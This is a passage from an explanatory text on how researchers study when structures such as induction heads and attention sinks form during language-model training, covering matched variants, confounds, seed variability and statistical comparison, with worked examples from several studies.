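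A head can also change function during training while staying at the same position in the network. Given the prompt "hot, cold; big, small; tall", some heads produce a vector that summarises the task, here giving the opposite. When researchers add this "function vector" to the activations for another prompt, the model tends to perform the same task there. In a 2025 study of 12 language models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads. They also removed heads and found that learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They suggest that induction heads make the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, but the order in which the two appear can't establish that on its own.

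Olsson and colleagues left open whether other mechanisms take over from induction heads later in training. Yin and Steinhardt's result is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it, because they measured success on tasks with examples, not the loss-based score.

To detect both kinds of change, researchers have to score the heads for more than one role. Two heads might give these results (the numbers are invented):

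| Head | Score | Step 1,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prefix matching | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| A | Function vector | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | Prefix matching | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The full table shows that head B took over the induction role while head A took on a different one. Tracking only head A's prefix-matching score would suggest that the model had lost its induction head, while tracking only the highest prefix-matching score in the model would show almost no change.

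## How are two variants compared so that only one thing differs?

A single training run can show when a structure formed, but not why it formed then. To find out why, researchers train variants, which are versions of the model that differ in one deliberate way, and compare their checkpoints. If the structure forms earlier in one variant and nothing else differed, the deliberate change is the likely cause. Any other difference that could have had the same effect is a confound.

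Apart from the deliberate change, two runs should match in seven respects:

| What must match | How it can differ by accident |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A new component also adds weights, or lets each position draw on more distant text |
| Data and their order | The two runs shuffle the same texts differently |
| Optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates | A software default changes between the runs |
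| Schedule | A warm-up set at 1 per cent of the run becomes shorter when the run has fewer updates |
| Initial weights | The same seed gives a changed model different weights |
| Probe set | One variant can read longer texts, so it predicts the same token from more context |
| Save schedule | One run has checkpoints every 100 steps and the other every 1,000, so their onsets have different margins of error |

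Aoyama and colleagues compared the final losses of models trained on texts of different lengths. They cut the test text into 64-token chunks so that every model predicted each token from the same amount of context.

Two variants diverge as soon as training starts, and this divergence is the effect researchers want to measure. Confounds come from other sources, often the software.

### How one change brings others

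A computer produces "random" initial weights by a fixed rule, so the same seed always gives the same list of numbers. The model takes its weights from this list in order. Suppose that the list begins 0.3, −1.2, 0.7, 0.1, −0.4, and that a tiny model has two layers with two weights each. Adding a component with one weight between the layers has this effect:

| | Layer 1 | New component | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
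| Baseline | 0.3, −1.2 | none | 0.7, 0.1 |
| Variant | 0.3, −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1, −0.4 |

Layer 2 has the same design in both models but starts with different weights. If the program then shuffles the training text using the same list of random numbers that set the weights, the order of the data changes too. The researcher has in effect changed the seed as well as the architecture, even though the seed number is the same. To prevent this, they can copy the baseline's weights into the variant, draw the new component's weights from a separate list, and reset the random-number generator before training starts.

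Changing a model's width, the number of entries in its activation vectors, also changes how far a training update can move each unit's output. Careful programming can't prevent this, because each unit in a wider model adds up more inputs. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, tends to change each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If a unit has n inputs of about size 1 and all the weight changes push its output in the same direction, one update moves the output by about ηn. At η = 0.001, that is about 0.5 for 512 inputs and 1.0 for 1,024.

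A wider model takes larger steps at the same learning rate, which alone may make it form a structure sooner or become unstable. Lowering its learning rate would compensate, but then the models would differ in both width and learning rate. It is better to train each width at several learning rates. If the wider model forms the structure earlier at all the rates that work well, the learning rate is an unlikely explanation.

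### An audit of two runs that share a beginning

In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) took precautions against shifted random numbers and checked that the precautions worked. They trained small networks to read digits from 0 to 4 and, at each position, output the remainder when the running total is divided by 5. The training sequences had up to 40 digits, and the main test used 80. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they keep a stored state and update it as they read the sequence. In some variants, an extra attention module makes a small correction to each update.

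For each seed, Goo and colleagues copied all the shared weights from the same baseline and drew the module's weights from a separate random stream. They then restored the state of the random-number generator and gave every variant the same training sequences.

Their strictest comparison involves two variants that should be the same model for more than half of training. Both have the module in the top layer. One keeps the correction at constant strength, while the other starts to phase it out at update 24,000:

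| Update | Limit on the correction, constant variant | Limit on the correction, phased-out variant | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Same weights and data stream |
| 24,000 | 0.05 | 0.05, about to fall | Same weights and data stream |
| 36,000 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0 | Final comparison |

Given the audit, any difference at the end must come from what happened after update 24,000. Repeats of the constant runs also reproduced the earlier final weights exactly, which rules out chance variation in the arithmetic.

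On sequences of 80 digits, average accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the constant correction and 73.9 per cent when it was phased out. Phasing it out raised accuracy by 2.6 and 7.4 points with two seeds and lowered it by 2.3 points with the third. Each pair of runs isolates the effect of phasing out the correction, but because the direction of that effect varied, three pairs are too few to conclude that removing the correction generally helps.

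Other comparisons in the study are less closely matched. One variant extends an existing attention layer further back instead of adding a module. It has 65,536 fewer weights than the variant with the module, and its attention covers 66 positions instead of 71. Goo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the difference in results to any one of these features.

They also trained a variant that keeps the module but blocks the gradient from flowing back through the module's inputs. The number of weights and the forward calculation stay the same, so only the training signal differs. Across seven seeds, average accuracy at 80 digits fell from 70.8 to 65.3 per cent, and accuracy fell in six of the seven pairs.

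Which variant learned faster depended on the accuracy threshold. With the gradient blocked, the networks reached 95 per cent accuracy on 40-digit sequences 571 updates earlier on average, but among the six seeds that also reached 99 per cent, they did so 3,083 updates later. Relying on a single threshold can therefore be misleading even when the variants are well matched.

### Making induction heads easier to form

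A more informative experiment changes one step of a proposed mechanism and predicts what should follow. In a standard transformer, an induction head relies on an earlier head to copy information about each token into the next position. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by mixing each key with the key before it:

k̃(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

They call the result a "smeared key". Each head learns its own value of α, which the function σ converts to a fraction between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

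In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head should attend from the last B to C. Suppose that the head's query scores 10 against the key for B and 0 against the other keys, and that σ(α) is 0.1:

| Position | Token | Score with ordinary keys | Score with smeared keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 1 |

This head attends to B when the keys are ordinary. Smearing the keys makes it attend to C instead, because most of C's key then comes from the B before it. A one-layer model with smeared keys can therefore contain an induction head.

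If induction heads produce most in-context learning, the sudden improvement should now occur in one-layer models and might come earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models acquired in-context learning they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers acquired in-context learning earlier than usual.

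The change adds only one number per head, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the difference. The models also trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the data can't explain it.

The main remaining doubt is whether smeared keys help only induction heads. They let every head search for a token by what came before it, which could also make other uses of context easier to learn. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They think the experiment identifies the simplest mechanism that greatly increases in-context learning, but large models may have others.

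### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) controlled a structure through the training loss instead of the architecture. They trained versions of BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden at random in a text. In ordinary training, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT predicts "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

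To measure this tendency, Chen and colleagues take the head that best identifies each kind of relation and use its attention to guess which words belong together. The unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, is the proportion of words this method matches to the right partner. They compute it on 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammatical structure.

A separate test, BLiMP, measured the model's knowledge of grammar using pairs of sentences with a small difference that makes one of them unacceptable. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

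In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rose abruptly at the start of the drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began its own rapid rise later in the drop. Chen and colleagues date each onset to the step where the slope of the curve increases most:

onset = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This order is what one would expect if grammatical attention helps the model to learn grammar, but a third process could have produced both changes. To test the connection, they added a term to the loss:

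L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over grammatically related words i and j

L_MLM is BERT's usual loss, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words. With a positive λ, attention between related words becomes costly, so training suppresses it. A negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The last column is the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, after further training on each task:

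| Variant | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Grammatical attention encouraged | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Grammatical attention suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing grammatical attention removed 7 of the 24 points by which the ordinary model beat guessing. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical attention is necessary for grammatical ability, and they acknowledge that the suppressed model learns other ways to represent some of what it lost. Encouraging grammatical attention didn't raise the BLiMP score, so beyond a certain level more of it doesn't help. That may also be why UAS and grammatical ability were not correlated among ordinary models with different seeds.

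The penalty also discourages every head from attending to related words for any purpose, and those words are often the best predictors of the hidden one. The suppressed model became worse at prediction in general, so its lower grammar score may be due to missing information rather than a lack of specialised heads. A control variant could penalise attention to words that are equally close but not grammatically related. If its loss rose as much as the suppressed model's while its BLiMP score stayed at 74 per cent, there would be much stronger evidence that the grammar score depends on grammatical attention.

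Stopping the suppression penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Stopping it at around step 6,000, when the suppressed model's loss was falling abruptly, gave the worst results. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as the model learning an alternative strategy.

These variants had received different amounts of normal training by step 100,000, because the penalty ended at different times. A variant could have done worse just because it had less time to recover. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the variants again, each 50,000 steps after its penalty ended, and found the same pattern.

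### Updates or tokens?

Researchers also have to choose whether to measure training in updates or tokens. Suppose two variants form a structure after 2,000 updates, one with batches of 0.5 million tokens and the other with batches of 1 million. They took the same number of updates, but the first processed 1 billion tokens and the second 2 billion, so the larger batch delayed the structure by a factor of two when measured in tokens. Updates are the natural unit if formation depends on how often the weights change, and tokens are if it depends on how much text the model has processed.

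For induction heads, neither unit is sufficient. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with batches of 4 to 512 texts and with texts of 4 to 2,048 tokens, changing one setting while they held the other constant. They added some larger models and six Pythia models, and fitted this law to the onsets:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of texts in a batch, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each text. Since each update uses B · C tokens, the number of tokens at the onset is

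N = U · B · C = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

If only updates mattered, the exponents in the first equation would both be 0. If only tokens mattered, they would both be 1. The fitted values lie in between, so changing the batch size moves the onset in opposite directions on the two scales. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the law gives:

| Texts per batch | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|
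| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million |

With each doubling of the batch size, induction heads begin to form after 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens. Whether larger batches speed up or delay induction heads therefore depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens, and a paper that reported only one measure would show only one of these effects.

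When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 models and predicted the onsets of the other 7, it mostly explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation. It also fitted the runs they repeated with other seeds. Model size made no detectable difference. Cross-validation is a better test than the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets in tokens, which overstates the law's accuracy. Both quantities contain B · C, which varies so much between the models that they would correlate even if the law predicted the number of updates poorly.

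The batch-size experiment has its own confound. All the models had the same peak learning rate, and the warm-up was always 1 per cent of the run, which is about 610 updates with 16 texts per batch but only 19 with 512. Larger batches also make the gradient less noisy at the same learning rate. The law therefore describes the effect of changing the batch size at a fixed peak learning rate. The exponents might be different if the learning rate were adjusted to each batch size.

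Changing the context size also changes several things at once. Longer texts mean more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs for an induction head to learn from, but they also make the right earlier token harder to find. To isolate repetition, Aoyama and colleagues held batch size and context size constant and selected training texts with more or fewer repeated pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster once the rise began, but had no significant effect on when it began. They infer that context size affects the onset by changing the number of tokens per update. The evidence is limited, because repetition and onset had a correlation of −0.64, and with so few settings a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

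### Three public models that differ in too many ways

Training variants is expensive, so researchers often compare models that others have already released. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads and attention sinks through about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. An attention sink is a head that attends mainly to the first token, regardless of the text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Pythia and OLMo are dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

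| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Tokens per update | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| First checkpoint | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least three induction heads | between 1.1 and 6.3 billion | between 10 and 23 billion | by 20 billion |
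| Half of all heads are sinks | between 80 and 300 billion | between 117 and 264 billion | between 104 and 419 billion |
| Sinks at the end of training | 58% of heads | 81% | 76% |

Sinks never formed in the first two layers of any model, and they appeared in the middle layers before they appeared in the layers just above those two. The set of induction heads also changed during training. Of the heads that met the criterion either when the first induction heads formed or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both times. Some early induction heads in Pythia turned into sinks, and removing them from the final model no longer affected induction. One early induction head in OLMoE came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token instead, and removing it still reduced accuracy.

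Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks take 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to form as induction heads. The size of this gap depends on the criteria, because Xu compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks. About nine heads were already sinks at OLMoE's first checkpoint, so the data can't show which kind appeared first in that model. The order is clearer in OLMo, where the induction heads were present while the share of sinks was still close to zero.

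Both pairs of models in Xu's paper differ in more than one way. The introduction presents Pythia and OLMo as differing in training text, and OLMo and OLMoE as differing in architecture. But Pythia and OLMo also have different dense architectures, different numbers of heads and training runs of very different lengths. OLMoE has twice as many tokens per update as OLMo and about seven times as many weights. Xu acknowledges later in the paper that text and architecture vary together in the comparison of when the first sinks appear. The paper also has only one run of each model, so some of the differences may be due to the seed.

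The comparison is even less certain because the order of the models depends on the unit of training. Measured in tokens, OLMo is the first to reach a checkpoint where half of its heads are sinks (264 billion), followed by Pythia (300 billion) and OLMoE (419 billion). Measured in updates, OLMoE is first (step 100,000), followed by OLMo (126,000) and Pythia (143,000). Neither order is certain, because the intervals between checkpoints overlap on both scales.

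Xu also describes the growth of sinks as sudden in OLMo and gradual in Pythia and OLMoE, and attributes the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture. In OLMo, the share of sinks rose by 63 percentage points between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart. It rose by 35 points over 73 billion tokens in Pythia, and by 39 points over 84 billion in OLMoE. All three averaged between 0.4 and 0.5 points per billion tokens. OLMo's rise looks more sudden mainly because it came later in training, where logarithmically spaced checkpoints are further apart in tokens. The rise may still have been abrupt, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

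### What model families can show together

Comparing model families that differ in many ways is useful for testing whether a pattern is general. If the same pattern appears despite different text, architectures and schedules, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one recipe. For example, sinks are absent from the first two layers in all three models, although three models are a small sample.

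*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which samples several model families by tokens, applies this reasoning to skills. It proposes an "implicit curriculum", in which different models acquire skills in a similar order even though nobody planned it. Order is easier to compare across families than the token counts at which skills appear. If one model acquires three skills at 5, 12 and 60 billion tokens and another acquires them at 20, 90 and 700 billion, the order is the same even though the token counts differ. The order is also the same whether training is measured in updates or tokens, because both counts only increase during a run.

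Model families could learn skills in the same order even if the earlier skills don't make the later ones possible. Most families train on similar web text, and all of them might learn frequent or simple patterns first. A skill with an easier test will also seem to appear earlier in every model. To find out whether a later skill depends on an earlier one, researchers would have to delay the earlier skill and see whether the later one is also delayed.

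### When timing becomes evidence of a cause

Even a perfectly matched pair of runs can't show that one structure causes another if the deliberate change affects both directly. For example, Aoyama and colleagues report that batch size changes when induction heads start to form, and that an earlier study found a similar effect on grammatical attention. The timing of the two structures would therefore be correlated across variants even if neither influenced the other.

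For timing to count as causal evidence, the change has to act on one structure in particular. Researchers can check this by measuring a third structure that should be unaffected. Suppose that they want to know whether structure A produces ability B, and use structure C as the control (the step numbers are invented):

| Variant | Onset of A | Onset of B | Onset of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
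| A made easier to form | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Larger batch | 1,500 | 1,650 | 2,250 |

When A becomes easier to form, A and B both form earlier while C forms at the same time as before, which is good evidence that B depends on A. With the larger batch, all three form 25 per cent earlier, so that variant has only learned faster in general.

In the smeared-key experiment, a general increase in learning speed can't explain why one-layer models acquired in-context learning, because ordinary one-layer models never develop much of it, however long they train. The BERT experiment is less conclusive because suppressing grammatical attention also damaged prediction in general. Holding selected activations fixed during training would be a more targeted way to block a structure.

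## How much of the result depends on the random seed?

Two training runs that share a seed and differ only in one deliberate change show the effect of that change for that seed. With another seed, the same change might do more, do nothing or have the opposite effect. Researchers can find out only by repeating the comparison with other seeds, and the number of repeats they need depends on how much the results vary from seed to seed.

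### Three sources of randomness

The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The hardware also adds randomness, because rounding can differ between two runs with the same seed.

Most studies change the initial weights and the data order together. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five Pythia models with nine new seeds each, with each seed controlling both. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Rivière and Trott (2025) analysed nine of these runs in *Start Making Sense(s)* and described them as trained on identical batches, but the differences they found could come from the data as well as from the initial weights.

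To separate the two, researchers have to combine each set of initial weights with each data order. Suppose that a structure forms at these steps (the numbers are invented):

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial weights A** | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| **Initial weights B** | 2,600 | 2,700 |

Here, changing the initial weights shifts the onset by 600 steps, and changing the data order shifts it by 100. If the last onset were 2,000 instead of 2,700, the effect of the data order would depend on the weights, and neither effect could be described without specifying the other factor.

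Researchers can test whether the hardware gives reproducible results by running the same stretch of training twice with the same seed. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) required the weights, the optimiser's stored values and the logits to match bit for bit. Comparing accuracy would be too weak a test, because two runs can diverge and still have the same accuracy.

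### How far a tiny difference can grow

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model checkpoint by a nominal 10⁻⁵, then trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies on the same batches. Copies started from step 2,000 disagreed on 35.7 per cent of their top predictions after 200 more steps. The disturbance changed 28 of 200 answers to common-sense questions, although accuracy stayed at 56 per cent. When training started from step 4,000, none of the 200 answers changed. The loss curve was smooth and did not show this difference between the two checkpoints.

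Runs with two other seeds also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but the sensitive ones came at steps 1,500 and 3,500. In the second run, the copies separated only about a quarter as far. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model further. It was much less sensitive, and its copies disagreed on 2.3 per cent of top predictions after 200 steps. The disturbance was artificial, so the experiment shows what small differences can do in some models but doesn't measure how much damage real rounding does.

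When researchers retrain a model to recover checkpoints that nobody saved, the new run may produce a different model even with the same seed, so they should compare its weights with a surviving checkpoint from the old run. To continue a run faithfully, they need the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, disturbing these averages made copies of a model diverge about as much as disturbing the weights did.

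### Comparing variants seed by seed

If y is the measured result, for example an onset, then one pair of runs with seed s gives

y(variant, s) − y(baseline, s) = δ + ε(s)

Here δ is the average effect of the deliberate change over all seeds, and ε(s) is the departure from that average with this particular seed. One pair gives only their sum, so researchers can't tell how much of the difference belongs to each. With n pairs, they can estimate δ by the average difference, whose standard error is

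SE = s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. In the digit-sum experiment by Goo and colleagues, the average gain from phasing out the correction was about 2.6 points over three seeds. Its standard error is about 2.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

It is better to compare runs seed by seed than to compare the averages of two groups, because a seed that delays one variant may also delay the other. These invented onsets show how much difference this can make:

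| Seed | Baseline | Variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,850 | −150 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 2,440 | −160 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 2,960 | −140 |

The variant is about 150 steps earlier on average. The standard error of this difference is about 6 steps if researchers use the pairing, but about 450 steps if they ignore it, which is too large to distinguish the effect from variation between seeds.

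Pairing helps only if the seed affects both runs similarly. Shifted random-number streams or a change in model size can prevent this. The same seed number gives models of different sizes unrelated initial weights (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*). For such cases, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, recommend an unpaired comparison, which assumes no correlation between the groups. This is conservative if the correlation is positive, because it overstates the uncertainty.

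Sellam and colleagues also propose a way to account for the limited number of test items. Their "Multi-Bootstrap" randomly draws new sets of seeds and test items from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result. The spread of results over many repetitions shows the combined uncertainty from both sources. Researchers should draw whole runs, not separate checkpoints, because 154 checkpoints from one run represent only one seed.

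### MultiBERTs and PolyPythias

Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artefact (one particular set of trained weights) and the procedure that produced it. Researchers had reported on the original BERT in thousands of papers, but it was often unclear which findings would still hold if the model were retrained. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BERT 25 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time.

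On most language tasks, the original model scored within the range of the 25 new ones, but it did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse at finding answers in a passage. Small differences in the training recipe may explain part of these exceptions, since Sellam and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original exactly.

They also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs, with the first two at steps 20,000 and 40,000. If the change in grammatical attention that Chen and colleagues saw in BERT came at the same step in these runs, most of it would fall between those two checkpoints.

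PolyPythias covers early training much better. It adds 45 runs to the Pythia family, nine for each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

To compare the runs, van der Wal and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions and trained probing classifiers on their activations. They measured whether two runs chose the same answers with Cohen's κ:

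κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the runs agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both runs spread their answers evenly over four options, p_e is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions.

Accuracy followed nearly the same course with every seed, apart from two outliers, but individual answers varied much more. On two science tests, agreement with the original run peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early on because they all started with the same wrong default answers. The models had only just begun to do better than chance at that point, so the peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

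Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall in the probabilities that models give to the next token. They averaged the divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)], summed over all possible tokens x

between models with different seeds, whose predictions are p and q. After a short initial phase, the models quickly became more alike and then quickly less alike. Larger models slowly converged again later in training, but smaller ones never did. Predictions of frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than predictions of rare words and content words. A study that tests only common words may therefore underestimate the influence of the seed.

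The probing classifiers in PolyPythias covered seven properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. With every seed, their scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. The directions the classifiers used changed fastest around step 2,000, just after the warm-up, and then settled roughly in line with the learning rate. Every run had the same learning-rate schedule, which may partly explain the regular timing, and running more seeds with that schedule wouldn't show whether it does.

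### Outlier runs and maps of training

Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both of them training 410-million-parameter models (seeds 3 and 4). They were also the only runs whose loss spiked.

With ten runs, this rule can miss outliers because they increase the standard deviation used to detect them. If eight runs score the same and two are equally poor, the poor ones lie only 1.9 standard deviations below the average, however bad they are. Reassuringly, the same two runs also stood out in the loss curves and in an analysis that used only the weights.

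That method comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. For each checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run passes through a few unseen states and that each state has its own typical statistics:

P(z, s) = Π p(s_t | s_{t−1}) · p(z_t | s_t), multiplied over all checkpoints t

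Here z_t stands for the statistics at checkpoint t and s_t for the state. A program finds the states and transition probabilities that best fit all the runs together. The result is a "training map", a diagram of the states and the paths between them.

Hu and colleagues trained 40 copies of a small transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some copies learned the general rule thousands of epochs before others. The quickest went straight from the first state to the one in which they solved the task, while slower ones passed through one or two "detour" states. In contrast, all 40 copies of an image classifier followed the same path.

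This difference came at least partly from network features that stabilise training. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard ones, batch normalisation and residual connections, from the image classifier, its runs took different paths too. When they added stabilising features, including normalisation layers, to the networks that learned arithmetic, the seed mattered less. A result that is stable across seeds under one training setup may therefore be unstable under another.

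PolyPythias used maps with five states. All the maps were straight lines except those of the two outliers, which entered one state early, never made the usual next transition and later returned to earlier states. These are the average steps at which runs moved from one state to the next, with their spread across seeds:

| Parameters | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
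| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million, without outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

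The largest models varied the most between seeds, even without the outliers. Results from only the four smaller sizes would have suggested that the seed had a much smaller effect.

The outliers' maps diverged from the others long before the outliers' accuracy fell, so the maps might give an early warning. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. With complete runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the time spent in each state explained 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy. However, the equation had about five adjustable numbers for ten runs, one of which was far worse than the rest, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds.

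### What an average over seeds can hide

Suppose that ten runs each jump from a score of 0 to a score of 1 within a few steps, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 1,100 and so on up to step 1,900. The average then rises by 0.1 every 100 steps:

| Step | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that have jumped | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
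| Average score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Although each run learned in a sudden jump, the average across runs looks like gradual learning over 900 steps because it reflects the share of runs that have already jumped.

Researchers should plot every run separately. They can also align the runs by their onsets before averaging, but this can create a false jump. Even a noisy curve with no real change has a steepest point, and averaging many such curves aligned at those points produces a jump. To reduce this risk, researchers can find each onset with half of the probe set and plot the scores from the other half.

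An average can also describe a result that no run produced. If six runs score 90 per cent and four score 10 per cent, the average is 58 per cent. In general,

average = p · (average of successful runs) + (1 − p) · (average of failed runs)

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The overall average can therefore rise smoothly because more runs succeed, even if no run ever has an intermediate score.

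Zhao and colleagues found this pattern by comparing final models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model. Using hundreds of seeds, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seed.

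The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which can change continuously, so they were not just a result of marking answers right or wrong. They appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, so some minimum size was necessary. But this happened at smaller sizes than those at which the most common score jumped.

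To test larger models affordably, Zhao and colleagues took a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

| Share of multiple-choice data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One cluster close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
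| Over 20% | All runs at about 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the lower cluster consists of models that hadn't learned to answer in the right format. All 80 runs began with the same lower layers, so fully independent training runs could vary more. The final scores don't show whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, but intermediate checkpoints could help answer that, as they did for the clusters in Saphra's text classifiers.

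### How many seeds are enough?

Many studies use three seeds, which is often enough to show that a large effect isn't a fluke but rarely enough to find unusual runs. If one run in ten is of an unusual type, the chance that three independent seeds all miss it is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. For other rates and numbers of seeds, the chance of missing it is:

| Rate of the unusual type | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 25 seeds |
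|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 35% | 7% |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 60% | 28% |

Researchers need 29 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one run of a type that occurs in one run in ten. Even if ten seeds all behave alike, the 95 per cent confidence limit still allows for an unusual type that occurs in up to about a quarter of runs.

### Continuing one checkpoint several times

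Researchers can also make several copies of one checkpoint and continue training each with a different data order. These copies, called forked runs, are identical up to the fork, so any later differences come from the data order or the hardware. For example, researchers could fork a run shortly before an induction head forms. If the same head becomes the induction head in every fork, the weights at the fork had already determined its location, but if different heads do, the location depended partly on the later data.

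Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find when later data order stops affecting which kind of solution an image classifier reaches. They trained two copies to the end, giving weights W₁ and W₂, and tested the networks in between:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1

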